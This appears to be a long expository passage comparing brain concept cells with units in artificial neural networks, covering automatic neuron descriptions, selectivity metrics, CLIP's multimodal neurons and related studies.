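If "days of the week" is a correct description of a unit, the unit should be active for every day of the week and inactive for everything else. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested both conditions on 300 of GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions (all at least 0.8).

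For the first half, they had another language model list words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. The unit was active for 64% of these (its precision). For the second half, they collected text that activated the unit and checked whether it fit the description. Only 50% did (its recall). The unit for days of the week responded to "Wednesday", but it did not respond to "Thursday" in one test sentence, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

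The recall figure may somewhat understate the descriptions' accuracy, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had written the descriptions from strong activations. But the low precision means that even the best descriptions often predict activity where there is none. They still contain information about their units, since descriptions paired with randomly chosen units had almost no success.

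The original scores missed these errors because each score came from only ten excerpts, five with the unit's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the wrong description would almost certainly score as high as the right one.

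Researchers therefore have to test a unit on near misses, such as "2001" here, to find out where it stays silent. The same is true of brain recordings. A neuron that stays silent for landmarks and animals could respond to Jennifer Aniston in particular or to the whole cast of *Friends*, and the Lisa Kudrow pictures helped distinguish between these possibilities.

### Later systems and their scores

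Automatic descriptions have become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Each feature is a direction in the network's activations. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds these directions by learning to rebuild the activations from a few components at a time.

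Several newer systems try to describe more of what a unit responds to. *Circuit Insights* (2025) mentions one that takes examples from the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and writes a description for each group. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a description into conditions that can each activate the unit. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead trains a model to produce a description directly from a feature's direction, but still judges descriptions by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

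Newer scoring methods also have weaknesses. In a method called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a piece of text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of a small GPT-2 model. The language models had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, where guessing would give 0.5. (This measure averages the accuracy on examples where the feature is active and on those where it is silent.)

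But the answer could be inferred from the examples without the description, because the software had usually cropped the active examples so that the strongest activation was in the middle. A rule that answered yes whenever the middle token was marked reached 0.979. The runs did not record which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code. A simpler rule that used only the number of marks depended less on this reconstruction and still reached 0.969.

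A high fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence for a description unless it is also higher than the scores of such rules. The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely gave the answer the middle token suggested in the few examples where that answer was wrong. The 2023 scores have a similar problem. OpenAI's files list each unit's top excerpts first, and a rule that predicted activity throughout the first five scored 0.227 on a sample of 400 units, while GPT-4 scored 0.160.

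Chen also built a fairer test by cutting natural text at random points. A commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the activations of 49 features when it was given the correct descriptions, and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. For an open model with eight billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. The descriptions therefore help predict activations but leave most of the variation unexplained.

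Researchers can also generate new inputs from the description. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system in which a language model proposes what an image unit responds to, generates or edits pictures to test the idea, and revises it. Its developers also tried it on artificial test units whose correct descriptions they knew. Human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of an earlier automatic method, and slightly preferred them to those written by people.

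### Describing monkey neurons in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used a similar approach on neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex: V1, the first stage of processing, and V4, an intermediate stage. Because a monkey could not view a million pictures, the team used "digital twins", artificial networks trained on earlier recordings to predict each neuron's response to an image. They kept only the neurons whose responses the twins predicted well enough, which left 438 in V1 and 205 in V4.

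The twins predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million images. For each neuron, the team selected the 15 images with the highest predicted responses. If the neuron was not mostly silent, they also selected the 15 with the lowest. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro model wrote detailed captions for these images, then summarised the captions to describe what drove or suppressed the neuron. One V4 neuron, for example, seemed to respond most strongly to glossy, round, eye-like shapes.

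To test the descriptions, the team used an image generator to make new pictures from them. They then rotated, resized and shifted each picture to suit the neuron, and used the twin to predict the neuron's response. For comparison, they adjusted random pictures in the same way. The table gives the share of neurons whose predicted response to the best picture was in the top or bottom 5% of responses to natural images.

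| Area and predicted response | Pictures made from the description | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|
| V4, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The gap between the two columns shows that the descriptions captured something that affected the twins' responses. The V1 descriptions also mentioned edges at particular angles. Physiologists have known since Hubel and Wiesel that many V1 neurons respond to such edges, but the team had not built this knowledge into the method.

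But the team never showed the new pictures to a monkey, so all of these responses are predictions. Lad and colleagues also warn that their captioning model, image generator and V4 twin were trained on similar collections of photographs. The models' outputs might be consistent for pictures of this kind even where the real neurons would respond differently.

The test is also fairly easy to pass, because about 60,000 of the 1.2 million images produce a response in the top 5%, and only the best generated picture has to reach that level. A description that is too broad could therefore pass if one of its pictures happened to activate the neuron strongly. The descriptions of what suppresses a neuron partly predict when it will be quiet, but the study did not use images that almost fit a description to check where it stops applying.

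Doing the same for concept cells would be difficult. A digital twin has to learn from a neuron's responses to many more images than a hospital session allows. A twin that receives only the image also couldn't predict a response that depends on whom the patient has met or which films they have seen.

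## How is a unit's selectivity measured?

A description such as "responds to dogs" doesn't specify how many dogs fail to activate the unit or how many other things activate it, so researchers also score units numerically. They use several scores, and the same unit can do very well on one and badly on another.

A hypothetical unit makes the scores easier to compare. Suppose there are ten classes of 100 images each, and one class is dogs. The unit's activation is 10 for 60 of the dog images and 0 for the other 40. Its activation is 4 for ten images in each of the other nine classes (90 images in total) and 0 for the rest.

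### Precision among the top images

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, scored units by their precision, the share of a unit's top images that fit its label:

$\text{precision}_N = \dfrac{\text{number of the top } N \text{ images that fit the label}}{N}$

Researchers studied two networks of the same design, one trained to recognise 1,000 classes of object and the other 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and cut out the part of each image that the unit responded to. Paid online workers then named a theme shared by the cut-outs and marked the ones that did not fit. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit their answers.

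In each layer, about 60% of the units had a precision above 75%. In a late layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units seemed to detect objects, although the network was trained only on scene labels. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit preferring a different type of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54).

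The invented dog unit has a precision of 100% because its top 60 images are all dogs. The 40 dogs it misses don't affect this score, but the choice of $N$ does. With $N = 100$, its top images are 60 dogs and 40 other things, so its precision falls to 60%, below the 75% threshold.

In the Zhou study, workers also chose each label after seeing the images, so the label was bound to fit fairly well, as did the patterns that people found for random mixtures of BERT's neurons. But besides measuring precision, Zhou and colleagues compared the active areas of their units with outlines of objects in 8,220 labelled images, and many units matched well.

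### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, wanted to know whether selective units matter more to a network than other units, and found that selectivity predicted this poorly. They adapted an index that neuroscientists use to compare a neuron's responses to different stimuli:

$SI = \dfrac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$

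Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class with the highest mean, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation for all the other classes. The index is 0 if every class has the same mean and 1 if only one class activates the unit. The dog unit's mean is 6 for dogs and 0.4 for the other classes, so its index is 5.6/6.4, or 0.875.

This is high compared with the averages of 0.22 and 0.35 that Leavitt and Morcos (2020) report in *Selectivity considered harmful* for the units of two networks that sort images into ten classes. The index also suits their work because it changes smoothly with the network's weights, so researchers can include it in the quantity that training optimizes. They could not do this with precision, which comes from ranking and counting images.

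The index compares averages, so it depends on where zero is set. Adding 5 to all the dog unit's activations would lower its index from 0.875 to 0.34, although the unit would separate dogs from other images as well as before. A high baseline firing rate lowers a neuron's index in the same way. For units that could have negative activations, Leavitt and Morcos first subtracted the lowest activation so that the index would still work.

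For convolutional units, Morcos and colleagues also averaged the activation over all positions in the image before calculating the index. A strong response to a small dog in one corner can therefore have the same average as a weak response across the whole image.

A unit can also get a fairly high index by chance, because the formula uses whichever class has the highest mean. Suppose a unit is active for a random 1% of images. With ten classes of 100 images, it would be active for about one image per class on average but two or three in the class with the most, which would typically give an index of around 0.5. Comparing the index with values computed from shuffled labels would reveal this, much as the 2005 team compared each neuron's AUC with those of random sets of pictures.

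As Morcos and colleagues point out, the index can be low even for a unit whose activation helps slightly in telling all the classes apart. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Units in networks trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, had a lower class selectivity index but more mutual information than units in networks trained without it.

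*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) also defines a "class selectivity index", but calculates it from the class labels of the images that activate a unit most, giving more weight to images with higher activations. This measure is closer to precision, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

### Hits and false alarms

Other scores treat the unit as a dog detector. They use its hit rate $H(t)$ and false-positive rate $F(t)$ at a threshold $t$, as the 2005 study did for concept cells. At a threshold of 5, the dog unit has a hit rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0%. Lowering the threshold to just above zero leaves the hit rate at 60% but raises the false-positive rate to 10%.

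If $a$ stands for the unit's activation, the AUC from the 2005 study is

$AUC = P(a_{dog} > a_{other}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_{dog} = a_{other})$

A randomly chosen dog image has a 60% chance of activating the unit, in which case its activation is higher than that of any non-dog image. Otherwise its activation is 0, and there is a 90% chance that the non-dog image it is compared with also has an activation of 0, a tie that counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.78.

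Maximum informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the difference is largest:

$\text{informedness}_{max} = \max_t\,[H(t) - F(t)]$

For the dog unit, this is 0.60 at any threshold between 4 and 10. A related score, recall at perfect precision, is the highest hit rate the unit can reach without any false alarms. It is also 0.60 here. It can be much lower than informedness, though, because a single image of something else with a very high activation can sharply reduce it.

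Average precision combines precision and hits. The researcher goes down the ranking one activation level at a time and, whenever the hit rate rises, multiplies the increase by the precision so far:

$AP = \sum_k (H_k - H_{k-1})\,P_k$

Here $H_k$ is the hit rate and $P_k$ is the precision after the images at level $k$ are included. At an activation of 10, the hit rate rises from 0 to 0.6 with a precision of 1. It does not change at an activation of 4. At an activation of 0, it rises by the remaining 0.4, but the list now includes all 1,000 images and only 10% of them are dogs, so the precision is 0.1. The total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64.

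None of these numbers is the chance that an image shows a dog, given that the unit is active. If dogs make up a share $\pi$ of the images, that chance is

$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{active}) = \dfrac{H\pi}{H\pi + F(1-\pi)}$

The unit is active for 60 dogs and 90 other images, so 40% of the images that activate it show a dog. Suppose there are 1,000 classes instead of ten, still with 100 images each, and the unit responds at the same rates. It is then active for the same 60 dogs but for 9,990 other images, so only about 0.6% of the images that activate it show a dog. The table compares the scores in the two cases.

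| Score | What it measures | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 60 | how many of the strongest responses are to dogs | 100% | 100% |
| Class selectivity index | how much higher the average response to dogs is, relative to the sum of the two averages | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| AUC | how often a dog activates the unit more than another image does | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Average precision | how consistently dogs come first in the whole ranking | 0.64 | 0.60 |
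| Maximum informedness | how well the best single threshold separates dogs from the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of active images that are dogs | how safely an observer can infer a dog from any activity | 40% | 0.6% |

The last row counts any activation above zero. If it counted only activations above 4, every image counted would show a dog in both cases. The unit's role in the network therefore depends on how later layers use its weak activations, which none of these scores measures.

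In brain recordings, the false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is estimated from so few pictures. The Jennifer Aniston unit responded to none of 80 other pictures, but a neuron that responded to 3.7% of all other pictures would have about a 5% chance of producing the same result.

### Units that the scores rank differently

Different measures can rank the same two units in opposite orders. The table adds three more invented units, tested on the same ten classes. The first responds only to a single photograph of a dog. The second has an activation of 6 for every dog and 5 for every other image. The third has an activation of 10 for every dog and every wolf (wolves are another of the ten classes) and 0 for every other image. The table assumes that tied images are ranked in random order.

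| Unit | Precision in the top 60 | Class selectivity index | AUC | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog unit above | 100% | 0.875 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| One photograph of a dog | 11% | 1.00 | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| All dogs slightly above the rest | 100% | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All dogs and all wolves | 50% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The unit for one photograph has a perfect class selectivity index, although it misses 99 out of 100 dogs. Leavitt and Morcos give a similar example of a unit that responds to ten pictures of cats and to no other image. They calculated precision over the 1,000 top-ranked images in a set of 10,000, of which 1,000 were cats. Besides the ten cat pictures, the top 1,000 would include 990 images with zero activation. About a tenth of those would be cats, so the unit's precision would be 0.11.

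By contrast, the unit that responds slightly more to dogs separates them perfectly but has an index close to zero. A later layer could use it as a reliable dog detector by subtracting 5.5 from its activation. The index would be a better guide if the later layer added noise, because noise could easily hide such a small difference.

The index for the unit that responds to dogs and wolves also depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes instead of ten, the wolves would barely raise the average for the other classes, and the index would rise from 0.80 to 0.998. An index close to 1 does not rule out a strong response to a second class, so the researcher has to look at the class averages separately.

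### Do the "object detectors" deserve the name?

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared these measures on a large set of units in AlexNet. Jeffrey Bowers, a co-author, defends the idea of grandmother cells in the brain. The paper also used Network Dissection, people's descriptions of synthesised images, and localist selectivity, the strictest measure. A unit meets the localist criterion only if every image of one class activates it more than any image of any other class, which is the same as an AUC of 1.

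No hidden unit in AlexNet passed. An earlier conference version, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, contrasts this result with previous reports by Bowers and others of such units in recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. Gale and colleagues also found that precision and the class selectivity index greatly overstated how selective AlexNet's units were. Even the most selective units missed many images of their preferred class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. The team found the same problems in units that other researchers had described as object detectors in two other networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. It concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

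The paper reports a false-alarm rate of over 99% for a unit that prefers a kind of butterfly, but this figure is easy to misread. It is the share of images above the threshold that did not show the butterfly, whereas a false-alarm rate is normally the share of non-butterfly images that were above the threshold. The two rates differ greatly because each class has only about 1,300 of the 1.3 million images in AlexNet's training set. If a unit detected all 1,300 butterflies, and 99 other images passed the threshold for each one, it would have about 129,000 false alarms. That is only 10% of the other images, so its informedness would be 0.90.

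The aeroplane unit that Bau and colleagues found in VGG-16 has a similar gap between its scores. Its accuracy of 85.6%, with aeroplanes and other pictures weighted equally, corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. If its error rate were the same for aeroplanes and other pictures, and one picture in 100 showed an aeroplane, only about 6% of the pictures that activated it above its threshold would show one.

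Whether such a unit is an object detector therefore depends on whether a detector has to identify the object by itself. If it does, Gale and colleagues are right that these units fail. But the network can combine the responses of several hidden units. If three units each had a false-alarm rate of 10% and their errors were independent, all three would respond to only 0.1% of the other images. Real units probably share some errors, so the improvement would be smaller, but a unit that detects an object poorly by itself can still contribute a lot to the network's answer.

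A unit's measured selectivity also depends on the choice of labels. More than 100 of the 1,000 classes in AlexNet's training set are breeds of dog. A unit that responded equally to every dog and to nothing else would be an excellent dog detector, but over 99% of the images that activated it would show a breed other than the one chosen as its class. Narrow classes explain little of the butterfly unit's result, because only a handful of the classes are butterflies. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by letting workers name any theme they liked, including dogs in general or parts such as heads. But without a complete list of the images that fit a theme, nobody can count how many the unit missed.

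Leavitt and Morcos responded indirectly to the group's earlier work by checking their main results with precision as well as the class selectivity index. Both scores fell when they trained networks to have less selective units, but the scores moved together less consistently when they trained one of their networks for very high selectivity. They suggest that the index rose for some units because those units responded to very few images, as in their cat example. These results support the complaint that a high index can be misleading, but they also suggest that the two scores usually agree for less extreme units.

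They also rejected some alternatives, including top-class selectivity, a measure from the conference paper. In their view, such measures depend partly on how accurate the network's answers are, so a researcher cannot use them to test whether selective units make a network more accurate. AUC and maximum informedness avoid this problem because they use only the unit's activations and the correct labels.

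### A search through a model of hospital records

More recent measures compare each unit with all the others in its network. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, applied one such measure to TabPFN, a network that predicts a missing column of a table from the other columns. They gave it data from a hospital's emergency department, such as heart rate and past admissions, and had it predict four outcomes, including death in hospital and transfer to intensive care. The concepts were diagnosis codes, ranging from broad groups of diseases to specific conditions.

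For each unit $i$ and concept $j$, the researchers first calculated the mutual information between the unit's activation and whether the patient had the diagnosis. They then found $p_{ij}$, the share of all units whose mutual information with that concept was at least as high, and defined two scores:

$\text{surprisal}_{ij} = -\ln p_{ij}$

$\text{selectivity}_{ij} = \dfrac{\text{surprisal}_{ij}}{\sum_c \text{surprisal}_{ic}}$

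A unit's surprisal for a concept is high if few other units carry as much information about that concept. Its selectivity for the concept is that concept's share of the unit's total surprisal over all the concepts tested. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, and one of them ranks first for transport accidents but exactly in the middle for nine other concepts. Its surprisal is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, for transport accidents and 0.69 for each of the others, so its selectivity for transport accidents is 6.9/13.1, or 0.53. If the researchers had tested only three other concepts, its selectivity would have been 0.77. Testing fewer concepts makes a unit look more selective, as does showing fewer pictures in a screening session.

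TabPFN has 12 layers of 192 units, or 2,304 in total. Most were neither salient nor selective for any particular diagnosis. For each of the four outcomes, Knauer and Rodner picked the pair of unit and concept with the best combination of the two scores. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations when the model was predicting transfer to intensive care. Its surprisal of 6.13 means that only four other units carried as much information about that diagnosis. For predicting admission to hospital, the best unit had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. These two results were statistically significant, but those for the other two outcomes, with selectivities of 0.53 and 0.30, were not.

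The unit with a selectivity of 0.30 ranked first of all 2,304 for transport accidents, which gave it the highest possible surprisal. Its p-value was still 1.00, because the correction for testing so many pairs is so strict that only the selectivity score, not rank alone, could make a result significant. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that their test assumes the scores are independent, although units in the same network influence one another and diagnoses overlap.

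They report finding no grandmother cells, because no unit responded almost exclusively to one concept. Even a selectivity of 1 would not have established one, because both scores depend on rank. A unit would get a selectivity of 1 if it ranked last for every other concept, even if it still carried some information about them. A unit can also rank first for a concept while carrying very little information about it, if all the other units carry less.

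In a follow-up study, *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) fixed part of this by replacing surprisal with the mutual information itself, scaled from 0 to 1. They also replaced the theoretical significance test with one that repeatedly shuffled the patients' diagnoses, keeping each patient's set together to preserve the overlaps between diagnoses. They left out diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases and used a newer, 24-layer version of TabPFN.

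Fewer than 1% of the units were significantly associated with particular diagnoses. The best pairs involved diagnoses such as cancers, obesity, depression and heart failure, but not congenital malformations or transport accidents. The new score, the new model or the removal of rare diagnoses could explain the change, so it is unclear whether the two significant units in the first study would have passed the better test. The number of concepts still affected the scores. Units associated with one of the 24 broad diagnosis groups had visibly higher selectivity than units associated with one of the several hundred narrower diagnoses, simply because the total in the formula had fewer terms for the broad groups.

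## Do artificial networks contain units like concept cells?

A fair counterpart to a concept cell would be a unit that responds to one person or thing and to little else. It would respond to photographs, drawings and the written name, and ideally to the spoken name too. Researchers would also have to test it on many other inputs, including closely related ones such as the person's colleagues. Most reports of such units cover only some of these requirements.

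### Face and cat units from unlabelled video

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could develop something like a grandmother cell from unlabelled pictures alone. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion adjustable weights on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network learned to rebuild its input from its own activations, with a penalty for having many units active at once.

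The researchers then tested each unit on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from other things. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time. Always answering "no face" would be right 64.8% of the time, so the unit made about half as many mistakes. The best units for human bodies and cat faces reached about 77% and 75% on tests with the same proportion of target images.

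Picking the best of many units on the test images inflates the score, but probably not by much here, because the best unit in the same network before training reached only 67.0%. Seeing faces during training also mattered, since the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5% when the team removed training images in which a program had detected a face. However, a much simpler method came fairly close to the original result. When the researchers compared the test images directly with 100,000 patches from the training images, the best patch reached 74%.

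The team tested the face unit on a large number of images, but they checked its invariance to size, position and head rotation with only ten faces for each test, and did not test whether it responded to names. The unit also responded to faces in general, so it was more like the category cells that Kreiman, Koch and Fried reported in 2000 than like a cell that responds to Halle Berry.

### How CLIP learns from captions

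Better candidates came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in early 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on images from the internet and their accompanying text. Training adjusted both networks so that an image scored highly with its own caption and poorly with the captions of other images.

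Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for this score:

$\text{score} = \dfrac{x^{T} W t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$

Here $x$ is the list of unit activations near the end of the image network, $t$ is the list of numbers for the text, and $W$ is a grid of weights. For a given caption, each unit raises or lowers the score by an amount that depends on its activation. CLIP can also sort images into categories without further training. A user writes a caption for each category, and CLIP assigns the image to the category whose caption has the highest score.

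Captions often depend on cultural knowledge. A caption for a photograph of a politician will probably name the politician, and a caption for a film still may name the film. A network that distinguished only shapes and textures would do badly at matching many of these captions to their images, so training favors units that respond to particular people and topics.

### The Spider-Man and "Friends" units

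Goh's team studied the last convolutional layer of the image network in four versions of CLIP, mainly a mid-sized one with about 2,560 units in that layer. For each unit, they looked at synthesised images, the dataset images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures.

The best-known example, unit 244, responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". The team compared it with a clearly less invariant unit from an older image network. That unit responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings of faces or to text.

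The Spider-Man unit is less selective, though. It also responds to real spiders, to spider-themed icons, and to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. Real spiders and Spider-Man have little in common except the word "spider". The Halle Berry unit in the 2005 study, by contrast, responded to her full name but not to pictures of Catwoman that did not show her.

The researchers found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to pictures of her. If a screening session had included no other pictures from the series, this unit could easily have looked like an Aniston unit. The human Aniston cell may have been similar, since it seemed to respond to Lisa Kudrow the next day.

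CLIP's image network receives written names only as pixels, so testing it with them is comparable to showing a patient a name on a screen, but not to playing the name aloud, as Quian Quiroga and colleagues did in 2009. Matching an image to text processed by CLIP's text network might be roughly equivalent to hearing a name. However, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* treats this match as less interesting, because CLIP was trained to produce it.

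The responses to written words also have limits. One unit for positive feelings responds to "thank you" in English, French, German and Spanish, although OpenAI had filtered the training data for English. But the team found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. Instead, Arabic or Chinese writing activated units for the region where people use that script.

### Units for people, emotions and regions

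Goh's team tested its Donald Trump unit more thoroughly than most. They collected images from the dataset across the unit's whole range of activation, including negative values, and sorted about 650 of them into categories by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. These included photographs, caricatures, slogans and campaign hats.

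The team also searched the internet for photographs of people giving speeches. The unit responded more weakly to close associates of Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, than to Trump. Its activation was strongly negative for Martin Luther King Jr.

This is better evidence of selectivity than a list of top images, because it includes images that activate the unit only weakly. It still does not establish how often the unit fails to respond to pictures of Trump. Most images produce activations near zero, so pictures of him that barely activate the unit could go unnoticed among them. The photographs of speeches help with this, but the team kept only those with a clear view of the face.

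Other units respond to a part of the world. The images that most strongly activated a unit for East Africa mostly showed flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations were much more common, and the images that produced them mostly showed people of African descent. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations could easily have misdescribed the unit. Goh and colleagues suggest that a flag is strong but rare evidence of a region, while people's appearance is weaker evidence found in many more pictures.

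Emotion units also respond to several kinds of evidence. A happiness unit responds to smiles and to the word "joy", and a surprise unit responds to "OMG!" and to shocked faces, even when most of the face is hidden. CLIP can match pictures to many more emotion words than it has emotion units, because it combines units. For the caption "I feel bored", for example, it uses a unit for relaxation and one for grumpiness. To check such combinations, the researchers raised the activation of the most important unit while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for the matching emotion word rose.

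### How common are these units?

The team judged 38 of 50 sampled units (76%) to be interpretable. Another nine responded to several unrelated things, each recognisable, and the researchers could make no sense of the remaining three. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%.

These judgements depend partly on the images and words that activate a unit most strongly. Such examples can suggest a pattern even for random mixtures of units, as happened with BERT. Goh and colleagues say that, in their experience, CLIP's units were easier to interpret than random mixtures, but they give no count for the mixtures.

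Many of the interpretable units respond to things other than people and places, such as a colour, a season, an art style or the number of similar objects in a picture. About 4% of units respond to geographical regions, which is roughly 100 units in the mid-sized model, though a looser definition would double this. The researchers estimated the share by checking how many of each unit's top five words were geographical, then adjusting for words such as "hockey" that suggest a country without naming it. They report dozens of emotion units but give no total for units that respond to a particular person.

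Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own. Trump was the only person for whom OpenAI's researchers found a unit in every version of CLIP, and his unit also helps to represent Mike Pence. The same is true of places. The researchers found that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they could not find a San Francisco unit or a simple combination of units for the city. A search for units that resemble concept cells therefore misses much of what the network can distinguish.

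### How written labels mislead CLIP

If a unit responds to both a thing and its name, the written name can produce some of the same activations as the thing. For example, one CLIP unit responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". In the formula above, this unit contributes to the "piggy bank" score in the same way whichever of the two activates it. When the researchers wrote dollar signs over a picture of a dog, CLIP could classify the picture as a piggy bank.

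To measure how often this works, the team printed a short text in the same eight places on each of 1,000 photographs. An attempt counted as a success only if the intended wrong answer became the most likely one. The text changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels.

| Text on the photograph | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
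| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

These words are not typical, because the researchers found some by looking for units that respond strongly to text and others by trying many short category names. An arbitrary label would probably succeed less often. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of one unit, because the text could have activated many others.

People make a milder version of this mistake. In the Stroop test, they name the colour of a word's letters, and they are slower and less accurate when the word names a different colour. CLIP, which cannot take longer over a difficult image, made many errors on the same task.

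CLIP's confusion of a written name with the thing it names does not make its units less like concept cells. Most concept cells that respond to both a person's picture and name do not distinguish the two by spike count either. A patient who reads "Halle Berry" on a screen does not think the actress is in the room, so other neurons must carry the information that distinguishes a name from a person. CLIP makes poor use of whatever equivalent information it has when it produces its final answer.

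### Picture-to-word units in a language model

CLIP was trained with captions, so it is not very surprising that some of its units respond to both pictures and words. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for such units in a model whose image and language networks had been trained separately. They used GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, and BEIT, an image network trained without any text. A single layer, the only part trained on captions, converted BEIT's output into the kind of input that GPT-J normally receives.

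When the researchers looked for the words closest to the layer's output, those words fitted the picture no better than words chosen at random. The layer therefore did not simply translate pictures into words, and the translation must have happened inside GPT-J.

To find the units responsible, the team had the model caption a picture and calculated a score for each unit $k$:

$g_k = z_k \dfrac{\partial y}{\partial z_k}$

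Here $z_k$ is the unit's value before its fixed function, and $y$ is the model's score for the first noun in the caption. The derivative measures how much $y$ would change if $z_k$ changed slightly, so a unit scores highly if it is strongly active and has a large effect on $y$. The team then used each unit's outgoing weights to list the ten words that the unit promotes most. One unit that responded to horses promoted "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

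For about half of the high-scoring units, at least seven of these ten words were ordinary English words. The lists matched the pictures better than lists from randomly paired units did. The team also chose 20 units for each of ten kinds of object and measured their responses to new photographs. The units were more active for their own kind of object than for the others.

The researchers also switched off the 6,400 highest-scoring units for each picture, which lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Switching off 6,400 random units from the same layers barely changed it. Some difference was almost certain, because the researchers had ranked the units by their estimated effect on that noun. The 6,400 units were about 1.4% of the 459,000 considered, so they were a large group rather than a single unit for horses.

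These units are broad compared with concept cells. One promotes "birds", "cages", "species", "breeding" and "insects". The experiments also used only pictures as input. A unit that responds to a picture of a horse and promotes the word "horses" connects the picture to the word, but a concept cell also responds when the patient sees the written name. Schwettmann and colleagues did not test whether the same units in GPT-J respond to written names.

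*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closer to this test by studying newer models that take both images and text as input. It compares units' responses to parts of images and to words. Some units responded mainly to images, some mainly to text, and some to both. Units that responded to both usually responded to related content in the two. The researchers based these findings on examples they inspected themselves, so the findings are a good reason to look for concept-like units but weak evidence of how selective the units are.

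### Selective units in untrained networks

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) tested whether a unit can be face-selective without having learned about faces. They used AlexNet, the image network from the earlier studies of object detectors, with random weights and no training. They showed it grey images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position.

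Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (0.6%) responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. At the team's significance level, about 20 would have done so by chance. The units also responded more to new faces from other collections. They responded less to faces with the parts rearranged, so a nose or an eye alone does not explain the result. Some still responded more to faces when the head was turned.

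In an earlier abstract from the same group, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Song, Baek and colleagues also reported face-selective units when they randomly permuted AlexNet's weights and compared faces with 15 other classes.

This seems to conflict with the study of YouTube frames, in which the best untrained unit was hardly better than guessing. Both results can be true because a unit may respond slightly but reliably more to faces on average and still separate individual pictures poorly. The matched images were probably also easier to separate than varied photographs.

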